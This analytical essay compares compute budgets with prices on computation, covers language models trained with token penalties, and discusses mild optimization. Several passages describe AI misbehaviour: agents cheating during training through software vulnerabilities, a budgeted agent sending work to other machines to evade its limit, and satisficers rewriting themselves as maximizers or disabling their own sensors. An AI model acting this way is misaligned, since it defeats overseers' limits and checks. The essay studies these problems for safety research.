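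For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of addresses correctly, which is 59 percent for a one-second network and 99 percent for a five-second one. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence achieved about 7 percent more utility on the same machine. Its advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly, because a quick network in the sequence had usually produced an answer even if the next letter came early.

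### Optimality up to a faster machine

It is hard to prove that a program is the very best for a machine, except in simple cases like this one. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if some fixed number k satisfies:

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every n above some minimum. V* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. In other words, a program meets the standard if a faster machine is all it needs to match its rivals, and the same speedup is enough however complicated the environment becomes. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they compare sorting methods and ignore constant factors in their running times.

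Under this standard, one program can serve any deadline. It first runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then for two seconds, then four, then eight. Just before the eight-second method finishes, almost 15 seconds have passed, and the program's latest answer comes from the four-second method. The program is always furthest behind just before a method finishes, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. In the mail simulation, this universal program on such a machine had higher throughput and accuracy than programs tuned to each arrival rate on the original machine.

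If time has a price instead of a deadline, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian use an aspiration level, the quality that a program designed for that price would have reached. The universal program stops at the first answer that meets this level, so it satisfices with a threshold that came from maximizing.

### When a price can replace a budget

With six seconds available, the mail sorter should run the medium procedure. A designer might hope to get the same result by charging for each second of computation. Mathematicians call such a charge a Lagrange multiplier, a price on a limited resource set so that someone free to use any amount chooses to stay within the limit.

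For example, suppose an agent has three plans and a budget of 60 units of computation.

| Plan | Computation used | Value | Value after a price of 0.005 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| B | 50 | 0.9 | 0.650 |
| C | 100 | 1.0 | 0.500 |

The budget rules out C, so the agent picks B. With no budget and a price of 0.005, it also picks B.

Hugh Everett published the general result in 1963 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Suppose a plan ranks highest when plans are ranked by their value minus the charge for their computation at a given price. Any plan that uses no more computation incurs no larger charge, so if it were also worth more, it would rank higher. The top-ranked plan is therefore the best available for a budget equal to the computation it uses. The argument makes no assumptions about the list of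 plans or their values.

Some budgets, however, have no matching price. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) noted in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* that this happens in many problems of practical interest. A matching price exists if the plans form a continuous range, each extra unit of computation adds no more value than the one before, and some mild further conditions hold. If the budget is too large to restrict the agent, the matching price is zero.

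Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give an example with smoothly diminishing returns. An answer is worth 1 − e^(−0.1t) after t seconds of computing, and each second of delay costs 0.04. It is best to stop after 9.16 seconds, when the next moment of computing adds as much as it costs. A time limit of 9.16 seconds would stop the computation at the same point.

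### The plan that no price selects

Now suppose plan B is worth 0.6 instead of 0.9. An agent with a budget of 60 still chooses B, because C exceeds the budget and A is worth less, but no price on computation would lead an agent to choose B.

| Price per unit | A, after the price | B, after the price | C, after the price | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.800 | C |
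| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.350 | 0.500 | C |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.100 | 0.000 | A |

Moving from A to B adds 0.1 for 49 more units, or about 0.002 per unit. Moving from B to C adds 0.4 for 50 more, or 0.008 per unit. B beats A only at prices below 0.002 and beats C only at prices above 0.008, so no price makes B the best choice.

Each of the mail sorter's three procedures is worth exactly 0.1 per second. At any price below 0.1 the slow procedure is best, and at any price above it the quick one loses least. At exactly 0.1 all three tie, so no price makes the medium procedure the single best choice, but a six-second deadline does.

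Returns like these are common in computation, because half of a proof or half of a working program may be worth very little. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that if the curve of best available compromises bends toward worse outcomes, a weighted sum of the goals reaches only the solutions at the curve's ends. Structural engineers have the same difficulty when they trade stiffness against material. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), trying more weights doesn't remove it. The paper also notes that hard limits can leave no solution at all. An agent with a budget of half a unit couldn't carry out even plan A, whereas an agent with a price always has a highest-ranked plan.

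Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution. A 1965 reply, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, objected that in some simple problems every price immediately gives a solution, but there seems to be no way to combine these solutions into even a reasonable approximation of the one wanted. Both claims hold for the three plans, since each price gives the correct answer for some budget but none gives it for a budget of 60.

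### When the stakes change

At a price of 0.01, the agent picks A. If all three values are 1,000 times as large, A is worth 499.99 after the price, B 599.50 and C 999.00, so it picks C. The choice depends on the ratio of the stakes to the price, as in the formula of Hay and colleagues. Under the budget, the agent still picks B.

| Values multiplied by | Choice at a price of 0.01 | Choice with a budget of 60 | Choice with both |
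|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 10 | C | B | B |
| 1,000 | C | B | B |

Doubling the values makes the agent with a price on computation use 100 units instead of 1. A designer who tested it on ordinary tasks would have seen it use very little computation.

Uncertainty about the stakes makes this worse. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its task is 1,000 times as important as usual. The expected values are then 1.999 times as large as usual, which is just enough to make it pick C. If its suspicion is almost always wrong, it will spend 100 units on many ordinary tasks. Under the budget, the agent picks B whatever it believes about the stakes.

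A budget can also stop a system too early when the stakes really are high. In Horvitz and Breese's example, multiplying the value of the answer by 1,000 raises the best stopping time from 9.16 to about 78 seconds. A system limited to 9.16 seconds gets an answer worth 600 instead of one worth almost 1,000.

A fixed limit doesn't respond to changes in urgency either. Horvitz and Breese found that doubling the cost of delay, from 0.04 to 0.08 per second, reduces the best stopping time to 2.23 seconds. If the system keeps computing to its old limit, the delay costs 0.73 and the answer is worth 0.60, so it would do better not to compute at all. A price that tracks the cost of delay adjusts to such changes, so it suits Horvitz's intensive care system better than a limit does.

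A constant price per second misrepresents a task with a real deadline, because a second has no cost before the deadline and no amount of computing helps afterward. Russell and Subramanian point out that, strictly speaking, no task has a constant price per second, because utility has a finite range and can't keep falling forever. They accept a constant price as a useful approximation over short periods.

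### Choosing the number in advance

A designer who wants to limit an agent's computation to a particular amount must choose a number with either method. A budget is easier to specify because the designer can measure seconds or units of computation directly. To set a price, the designer must also know how much utility is at stake and on what scale.

But choosing a budget well requires knowing how much computation each task needs. If every plan needed ten times as much as expected, A would use 10 units and B 500, and the budget of 60 would allow only A. If every plan needed a tenth as much, C would use 10 units and the budget would not restrict the agent. A price of 0.01 per unit doesn't protect against this second mistake either, because C would be worth 0.9 after the price, more than A or B. Both methods are based on the amount of computation, not on what the agent can do with it, so their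 effect weakens as algorithms improve.

With a budget, the agent also has to judge whether it can finish in time. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five leading AI agents across four environments. At each step of a task, the agent had to give upper and lower bounds on how much more of its budget it would need, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. Skill at the tasks correlated only loosely with skill at these forecasts (about 0.35). An agent that is good at its work may therefore start plans that it can't finish within its budget.

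### Unused computation

A budget gives an agent no reason to save computation. In the three-plan example, the agent uses 50 units to raise the value from 0.5 to 0.6, and it would use just as many to raise it from 0.5 to 0.5001. At a price of 0.01, it would stop at 1 unit in both cases. A budget limits effort on the most important decisions but lets the agent work just as hard on trivial ones. Using both a price and a budget, as in the last column of the table of stakes, addresses the two problems separately.

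Some training methods even discourage a model from using less than its budget. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains language models to reason within a stated number of tokens, the word fragments they produce. The reward depends partly on how far the answer's length is from the budget, and the penalty is much larger for going over than for falling short. A model that solves a problem with half the budget therefore gets a lower reward than one that solves it with exactly the full budget.

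Leftover computation becomes valuable if the agent can carry it forward. In the Go matches, for example, the budget for the whole game in effect put a price on each simulation. Everett recommends his method particularly for dividing limited resources among independent activities, since one price can apply to all of them. But this price changes as the budget runs down, so the agent must keep track of what it has left.

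### Average and absolute limits

Researchers who train AI agents usually represent a limit with a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second total to the ordinary process. The agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a budget B:

maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ B

The limit applies to the average cost, so the agent can exceed B on any one occasion if it spends less on others.

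With an average limit of 60 units, the agent can choose C with probability 59/99 and A with probability 40/99. It then uses 60 units on average and gets an average value of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for always choosing B. The price is about 0.00505 per unit, at which A and C are worth the same after subtracting the price of their computation, so the agent is willing to choose between them at random. Brooks and Geoffrion saw this connection in 1966. They wrote that if random choice makes sense for a problem, the planner should have allowed it from the start, and that the problem then becomes a linear program, in which prices always exist.

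An average limit is therefore much closer to a price than to an absolute limit. Under an average limit, the agent never selects B and can use 100 units in about six cases out of ten. An average limit doesn't address the worry that one very large effort could do harm. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses the stricter version, which limits each run separately.

Averages can also hide which limits an agent breaks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a budget of 10 units and half have a budget of 100. If it uses 20 units on each small task and 90 on each large one, it uses 55 on average, which equals its average budget, but it exceeds every small budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, avoid this by keeping a separate constraint for each budget. They also tell the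 agent at every turn how much of its budget remains.

### Budgets and penalties in trained language models

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to meet a budget on average answer length, adjusting the price on length as training proceeds. After each batch of answers, the price rises if the average length is over the budget and falls if it is under. If the answers stay within the budget, the price drops to zero and training continues as if there were no limit.

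The first version of the self-adjusting price applied to every token, and it pushed the model toward extremely short answers because shortening an answer raised its reward even when the answer was already well within the budget. The next version applied only to tokens over the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a small mathematical reasoning model went from 51.1 percent correct with an average of 5,176 tokens to 50.3 percent with 2,462. A model trained with a fixed penalty on length got 47.2 percent correct with 3,277 tokens. On a second model, the self-adjusting price again gave shorter and more accurate answers than the fixed penalty, although accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than before training.

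Ordinary training with no charge for length also shortened the first model's answers, to 3,484 tokens, so the price doesn't account for all of the shortening. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much accuracy their method can lose, which they acknowledge is often loose. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the bound is 50 percentage points.

Lamb and colleagues study agents that must divide one budget across many turns. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to carry out requests by writing code, with limits on tokens, steps or calls to other software, and compared eleven training objectives. One stopped each attempt as soon as the budget ran out. Another let the attempt continue but gave a reward of −1 for any overrun, whether or not the task succeeded. Others penalized overruns in proportion to their size, penalized all use from the first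 unit, or applied a price that training adjusted separately for each budget.

The untrained models struggled to succeed within their budgets, even though they were shown how much was left. Training with penalties for overspending improved this substantially, including on budgets not used in training. No objective was best on every measure. The fixed reward of −1 generally gave the best compliance with the budget, while a penalty that grew with the size of the overrun and then leveled off most often gave the most successes within a particular budget. Lamb and colleagues used the same random seed for every method in each setting, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

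Letting attempts run past the limit can help training, because the model may learn from a long attempt how to solve a task that it hasn't yet solved within the budget. But this training penalizes overruns rather than imposing a hard budget, so something outside the model must still stop it if the limit has to hold.

### How mild an agent with a budget is

An enforced cap on computation limits the agent's effort however high the stakes, but the agent still takes the plan it ranks highest within the cap. If the traveler has time to consider ten options before the ticket office closes, and the fourth is to phone in the false report of a fallen tree, she makes the call, because it takes very little thought and ranks highest. A budget excludes harmful plans only when they need more computation than it allows.

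An agent with a hard budget also has a reason to get more from each unit of computation. The mail sorter's 7 percent gain is a harmless example. Suppose the values in the three-plan case are 1,000 times as large. A budget of 60 limits the agent to B, now worth 600, and if it finds a way to carry out C in 60 units, it gains 400. An agent with a price of 0.01 per unit and no budget already uses 100 units for C, so saving 40 of them is worth only 0.4.

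The agent could make that gain by using a better algorithm or by having a different computer do the remaining 40 units of work. Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as fixed, but sending a request to another machine is an ordinary action in the world, and nothing in V counts against it. To prevent this, the designer would have to include work done elsewhere in the limit and make sure that the agent couldn't change how anyone counted it. The higher the stakes, the more the agent would gain by getting around the limit, while an agent that pays a price for computation can buy the extra computation.

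## Language models trained with a value-of-computation reward

Researchers have since taken up Russell's suggestion that programs could learn the value of a computation from experience, first on small decision problems and then on language models.

### Learning to score computations

*Learning to select computations*, by Frederick Callaway and colleagues, starts with two quantities that a program can calculate to estimate the benefit of a computation. The one-step benefit is often too low an estimate and the value of perfect information is too high, so the program only has to learn where the true benefit lies between them.

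Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, gives each computation a score:

score = w₁ × one-step benefit + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant part − w₄ × cost

For a simulation of one move, the relevant part is that move's winning rate. The first three weights add up to 1. The program runs the computation with the highest score and stops when no score is positive. An optimizer finds the weights by trying different sets on thousands of practice problems and keeping the set that has the highest reward after subtracting the cost of computation.

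The one-armed problem shows why this helps. After one simulated win, the one-step benefit of another simulation is zero, but perfect information about the new move is still worth 0.042. If these two quantities each have a weight of 0.5, the cost weight is 5 and each simulation costs 0.001, the score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.042 − 5 × 0.001 = 0.016. The score is positive, so the program continues.

In tests with two to five options, the learned policy earned 99.1 percent as much as the optimal one (0.6535 against 0.6596), while the one-step rule earned 0.60. A neural network that learned the task without these features earned 0.58, despite training on more than five times as many problems. On small planning problems, the learned policy reached 98.4 percent of the optimum.

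Callaway and colleagues also simulated an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty was 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado badly damaged. Choosing which weather simulation to run next took a few milliseconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy made better decisions than a policy that spread the simulations evenly. Running a simulation carried no penalty, so only the 24-hour deadline limited how many the manager could run.

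### A reward for a chain of reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied Russell and Wefald's formula to the text a model writes before answering, called a chain of thought. They treated each token as a computation and rewarded a chain as follows:

reward = ln P(correct answer | question, chain) − ln P(correct answer | question) − 0.1 × tokens in the chain

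The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Because they are logarithms, a rise from 1 to 10 percent counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 percent. The model supplies both probabilities, so the method needs no separate system to judge the reasoning.

The training loop has four steps:

1. The model writes four chains for each question.
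2. The formula scores each chain.
3. The procedure subtracts the average score for that question and discards every chain that falls below it.
4. The model trains on the surviving chains, and the loop begins again.

De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds, starting with 1,024 questions and working up to 4,096. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of answering a question correctly without reasoning, and writes these four chains:

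| Chain | Tokens | Chance of correct answer | Benefit | Cost | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90% | 1.50 | 4.0 | −2.50 | +0.94 |
| 2 | 60 | 95% | 1.56 | 6.0 | −4.44 | −1.01 |
| 3 | 45 | 30% | 0.41 | 4.5 | −4.09 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 20 | 10% | −0.69 | 2.0 | −2.69 | +0.74 |

Chain 2 gives the best chance of a correct answer, but the penalty for its 20 extra tokens far exceeds the benefit. At this penalty per token, ten more tokens raise the reward only if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by more than about 2.7. Chain 4 makes the model less likely to be right but is kept because it is short. De Sabbata and colleagues allow for discarding chains that end in a wrong answer, which would usually remove chain 4.

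The chance of answering correctly without reasoning is the same for all four chains, so it cancels out when the procedure subtracts the average. If it were 50 percent instead of 20, the same two chains would survive. The published loop therefore compares chains only with one another, and it includes a comparison with answering immediately only if the model happens to write an almost empty chain. This is a weaker test than Russell and Wefald's, which checks whether a computation is worth running.

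### Tokens saved and accuracy

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's Llama model, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared their method with STaR, which uses a similar training loop but keeps any chain of reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and with prompting the original model with five worked examples.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled, average of four datasets) | Tokens per answer |
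|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| 3 billion | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| 3 billion | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| 8 billion | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| 8 billion | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut token use by 23 percent compared with STaR on the smaller model and by 32 percent on the larger one. On the smaller model, the saving ranged from 36 percent on school science questions to 13 percent on logic puzzles. On the larger model, it was 23 percent for science and about a third for commonsense questions, arithmetic and logic. The gains in accuracy over STaR were within the margins of error, as were the slight losses on logic puzzles for both models.

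On a broader set of exam questions that neither method had used in training, the reward cut token use by 36 percent on the smaller model and 28 percent on the larger. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.5 percent, and the larger model's fell from 40.2 to 36.4 percent.

Both models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained with this reward wrote shorter chains for easy problems than for hard ones, as Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, but STaR had much the same effect. A question counted as easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. The larger model's chains were 36.0 percent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones with the new reward, and 35.9 percent shorter with STaR. Only the smaller model adapted noticeably more with the new reward, which made its chains 50 percent shorter on easy questions, compared with 34 percent for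 STaR. Both models also wrote less on hard questions with the new reward than with STaR.

### Deciding separately when to stop

The 2024 method retrains the whole model for one price. Several papers from 2026 leave the reasoning model alone and train a small add-on to decide when it should stop. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, maximize this quantity:

accuracy − λ × tokens

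Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty per token. At a λ of 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point to be worth writing. Ehab and colleagues had a model solve thousands of problems, interrupted it after every paragraph, and made it answer immediately. This measured how accurate it would have been at each stopping point. The add-on trains on these results and learns to use the model's internal activity to decide, at the end of each paragraph, whether to stop.

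Earlier methods stopped once the model was confident enough in its answer. Suppose two half-finished solutions each have a 50 percent chance of being right. Another 2,000 tokens would complete a check that raises the first solution's chance to 90 percent, but the second is making no progress. At a λ of 0.00001, the penalty for those tokens is 0.02, so the model should continue the first and abandon the second. A confidence threshold must treat them the same way. Ehab and colleagues prove that even the best threshold can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal stopping rule's reward. In their tests, OS-Pruner shortened reasoning by 20 to 60 percent with little loss of accuracy, and it also shortened the output of a model others had already trained to be brief.

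Ehab and colleagues trained a new add-on for each price. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this retraining by separating predictions from prices. Its add-on predicts whether the current answer is right, whether a later one will be, whether the final one will be, and whether the current and final answers agree. These predictions don't depend on the price of a token. A much smaller rule combines them with the price, and only that rule needs refitting when the price changes.

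On mathematics tests unlike the training data, this add-on saved 41 percent of tokens on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 51 percent on one with 7 billion, with no loss of accuracy. OS-Pruner saved 26 and 46 percent, but its result on the smaller model varied widely between training runs. When Ni and colleagues allowed a one-point loss of accuracy, the two methods saved nearly the same share of tokens on the smaller model. They read these figures off curves drawn from the test results, which probably overstates the savings of both methods. The add-on's advantage in training is clearer. On the larger model, it took about 55 times fewer GPU-hours than OS-Pruner to cover five levels of the penalty on computation.

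Another way to account for the cost of computation is to discount the benefit of acting later, as Horvitz did for the ventilator. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 at each checkpoint. If that factor is 0.9, waiting two more checkpoints is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success from 60 percent to at least about 74 percent. Success means choosing the action the model would have chosen after its full reasoning, so at best the model takes the same action after writing less text.

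### A price that the user sets

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, also used a penalty on reasoning tokens to train its commercial model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The prompt gives an effort level from 1 to 100, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as the level rises. Training compares the model's answers only with others at the same level, so a long answer at high effort is never ranked below a short one at low effort.

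DeepSeek explains the design as choosing the length that maximizes the chance of solving a problem minus a penalty for each token used. If the benefit of further tokens falls exponentially with length, each cut in the penalty by a factor of 2.7 adds the same number of tokens. If the penalty also falls exponentially with effort, equal steps in effort should produce roughly equal steps in length.

| Test | Success at effort 25 | Success at effort 100 |
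|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex, very hard mathematics | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The higher level used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the gain came by levels 60 to 80, which used less than half as many tokens as the maximum level.

DeepSeek also caps the total deduction. Suppose the deduction is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens and the cap is 0.3. Tokens beyond the first 30,000 then add no deduction. An attempt that takes 200,000 tokens and succeeds half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is better than giving up. Without the cap, it would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The cap therefore has the opposite effect to a compute budget, because it removes the penalty for continuing long attempts.

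Subtracting an uncapped cost can give failure a higher reward than success. If a correct result is worth 1 and each use of a software tool deducts 0.1, a model that succeeds after 12 uses gets −0.2, while one that gives up immediately gets 0. *CARE-PO* (2026) prevents this by multiplying the value of the result by an efficiency factor, so that every success scores above every failure. *SHAPE* (2026) keeps a deduction for length but arranges the rewards so that correct solutions always outscore incorrect ones. Both methods give up part of the original idea, since a value-of-computation agent is supposed to abandon a problem when the cost of solving it exceeds the value of the solution.

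### The reward, the behavior and the goal

OS-Pruner is trained to find the stopping rule that maximizes the combined utility, but the resulting behavior may differ from that objective. DeepSeek warns that its formula is only an approximation, partly because the effort instruction can change how the model approaches a problem as well as how long it reasons. When DeepSeek ran the model in three coding programs, more effort always produced longer output, but in most cases success leveled off or dipped at some intermediate settings.

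An agent that maximizes combined utility would also think longer about questions that are worth more. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with stated point values and a token budget shared across the questions. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and spent fewer tokens on later ones. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths, respectively. The study did not test any of the systems described above, but it shows that telling a model to maximize a score does not ensure that it divides its effort accordingly.

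The reward alone can't establish whether such a model has a goal. A model trained at a price of 0.1 per token may have acquired only a habit of writing short chains, like the nephew who buys the first car that scores 0.80. If tokens became free, it would keep that habit until someone retrained it. In the system of Ni and colleagues, the step that refits the stopping rule takes the price into account, as the uncle does, and the model that does the reasoning never receives the price.

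Using fewer tokens is not evidence that a model pursues the answer any less. The add-ons leave the reasoning model's weights unchanged, so it still aims at whatever it aimed at before. With the add-on of Ni and colleagues, it reaches the right answer as often with about half the text.

A token price also applies in the same way however a model gets its answer. DeepSeek reports that its agents frequently tried to cheat during training, for example by exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or extracting answers from a server that supplied software packages. DeepSeek does not connect this to the token price, but copying an answer can take fewer tokens than working it out, and the price would then favor copying. DeepSeek responded by restricting what the agents could access on the computer and the network.

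## Painting one car pink, and what mild optimization requires

A penalty on tokens makes a language model think less about a task, but it doesn't settle how far the model should go in carrying the task out. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) illustrated this question in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, which lists the research problems in building a highly capable AI that could paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. In the simplest version of the job, a person asked to paint one car would paint it, check it and stop.

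### Why the job never looks finished

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink at the end and 0 otherwise. The AI still has reason to keep working after it paints one car, even though a second pink car adds nothing to its utility. It maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that at least one car is pink, and that probability never reaches 1 because the camera may be faulty or the AI's memory of painting the car may be wrong.

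Suppose each painted car has an independent 1 percent chance of not being pink. The AI's expected utility, which is the probability that at least one car is pink, is 0.99 with one painted car, 0.9999 with two, and 1 − 0.01ⁿ with n. Each additional car raises it, and the utility function has no penalty for painting more. The AI therefore paints every car it can reach and then builds more to paint.

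The LessWrong entry *task goal* makes the same argument about the enchanted broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" story, which fetches water for a cauldron until the workshop floods. Even if the broomstick has to finish by one o'clock and gains nothing from overfilling the cauldron, it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket always helps a little. The deadline limits how long the broomstick works, but not how many buckets it fetches in that time or what effects it has after one o'clock.

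The gain from each extra bucket is tiny, and a person would ignore it. A maximizer ignores a tiny gain only if something else in its utility function outweighs it.

### What a threshold allows

The obvious repair is to set a threshold on expected utility. If the AI accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success, painting one car qualifies. According to *task goal*, this rule appears to describe a limited task, because it doesn't keep ranking plans higher as they become more laborious.

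But painting every car in the country also passes, and the rule doesn't favor the modest plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing as a restraint on AI and acknowledged this flaw. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) illustrates it with an AI that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent probability. The first plan the AI considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan may well pass. Satisficing works if the search finds easy plans before extreme ones, but the threshold doesn't ensure that order.

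An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold can also accept one that is needlessly bad. *Other-izing*, an entry on Arbital, a website that published Yudkowsky's work on AI safety, considers a plan worth 0.98 and a threshold of 0.95. The agent could follow that plan 97 percent of the time and do something worthless the other 3 percent, since 0.97 × 0.98 is just above 0.95.

The more serious difficulty is that an agent able to change its own program can meet the threshold by ceasing to be a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued this from a simple inequality:

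E(U, if a maximizer of U is at work) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U is at work)

A maximizer does at least as well on average as a satisficer, because it always makes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The exception is when others penalize maximizers for being maximizers. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting its program is simple, it can reach its threshold more easily by rewriting itself as a maximizer.

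Readers of the post objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. They were right, and Armstrong's title is too strong as a general claim. In most cases, a satisficer has nothing against becoming a maximizer. But one reader gave a case where it has to become one. A contestant on a game show has a threshold of nine paper clips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, so she would expect 9, which meets it. She could avoid rewriting herself by fixing her whole strategy before the show, but she would have to choose the same strategy as a maximizer.

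Where the threshold applies also matters. If the contestant wants the expected number of paper clips to be at least nine, she can accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of winning 10¹⁰¹ paper clips, because the expected number is ten. If her utility stops rising at nine paper clips, that gamble is worth almost nothing to her. But then she is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, like the car painter, and will work to make sure she gets nine.

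Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again doesn't help either. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that an agent could satisfy this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once it passed the threshold, because it would then receive no evidence that could lower its estimate.

### The requirements

Arbital gives the name "other-izer" to a still-undiscovered rule that neither maximizes nor satisfices. Arbital also rejects meliorizing, which replaces the current plan only with a better one. A mild agent's rule would need to meet three requirements.

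A rule for mild optimization must be workable for a bounded agent, so it can't require comparing every possible action. It must also be reflectively stable. Satisficers and meliorizers may fail this requirement because, although they approve of building copies of themselves, they may also approve of building a maximizer. The rule must not count delegating to a powerful optimizer as mild just because it takes the agent little effort. Finally, the degree of mildness should be adjustable, so that a designer can ask for more or less effort without changing anything else.

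These requirements apply to the whole system. An AI could accept a modest plan for the car while some part of it tried to save memory "as far as possible", with no limit on how it did so. Mildness also differs from having little impact on the world. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI with a penalty for side effects that tries as hard as it can to avoid them, using every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it.

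Taylor and colleagues also observe that many existing AI systems are mild only because they lack the resources to optimize harder. Game designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. Taylor and colleagues wanted a way to penalize excessive optimization directly, but nobody knew how to measure it. They suggested, among other things, building simple video games with bugs that only a very clever sequence of moves could exploit, and seeing which agents exploited them.

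### The compute price as a dial

An agent with a penalty on computation easily meets the first requirement, because theorists designed such agents for limited computers. Changing the penalty also seems to be a way to adjust how mild the agent is. Suppose the AI has three plans for getting a pink car. It can paint the car outside (plan A), break into a garage and paint a second car there (plan B), or break into a factory and turn its whole output pink (plan C). Working out how to get into the garage takes a lot of thought, but extending the method to the factory takes little more.

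| Plan | Probability of success | Computation used | Value at a price of 0.01 | Value at a price of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the car outside | 0.99 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.989999 |
| B: a second car | 0.9999 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.999890 |
| C: the factory | 0.999999 | 12 | 0.880 | 0.999987 |

At a price of 0.01 the AI paints one car, at prices between about 0.0011 and 0.00005 it chooses Plan B, and at 0.000001 it takes over the factory. So the designer can adjust the price until the AI does what a sensible painter would do.

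Now suppose plan C also needs only 1 unit of computation, perhaps because someone has published the factory's passwords. Plans A and C then incur the same charge, so C is worth 0.009999 more than A at any price. Above a price of about 1, the AI does better by not acting, but no price makes it paint one car.

### Why the priced agent is still a maximizer

The three plans contain the whole argument, which has four steps.

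1. The price charges for deliberation and not for effects. The charge is the same whether the agent then paints one car or ten thousand.
2. The ranking of outcomes therefore stays as it was. If two plans take equal thought, the agent prefers the one it would have preferred with no price at all.
3. The agent's effort grows with the stakes, because its choices depend only on the ratio of the stakes to the price.
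4. The agent welcomes any change that raises its utility or cuts its costs, including making another optimizer whose computation it doesn't pay for.

The agent therefore chooses an extreme plan whenever that plan is worth more and takes little enough computation to find. If it had painted its car and someone then handed it plan C, fully worked out, it would switch at once, while a mild agent would have no reason to.

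The fourth step also bears on reflective stability. The agent wants to keep maximizing its combined utility, so its maximizing is stable, but the modest behavior that the cost of computation happened to produce is not.

### The case for a price

A high price on computation does keep an agent's thinking very short when its utility is bounded and its designer knows the stakes. The car painter's utility can't exceed 1, so once the AI has plan A, worth 0.99, further thought can gain it at most 0.01. If each unit of computation costs 0.01, the theorem of Hay and colleagues limits the AI to at most one more unit on average, however clever it is.

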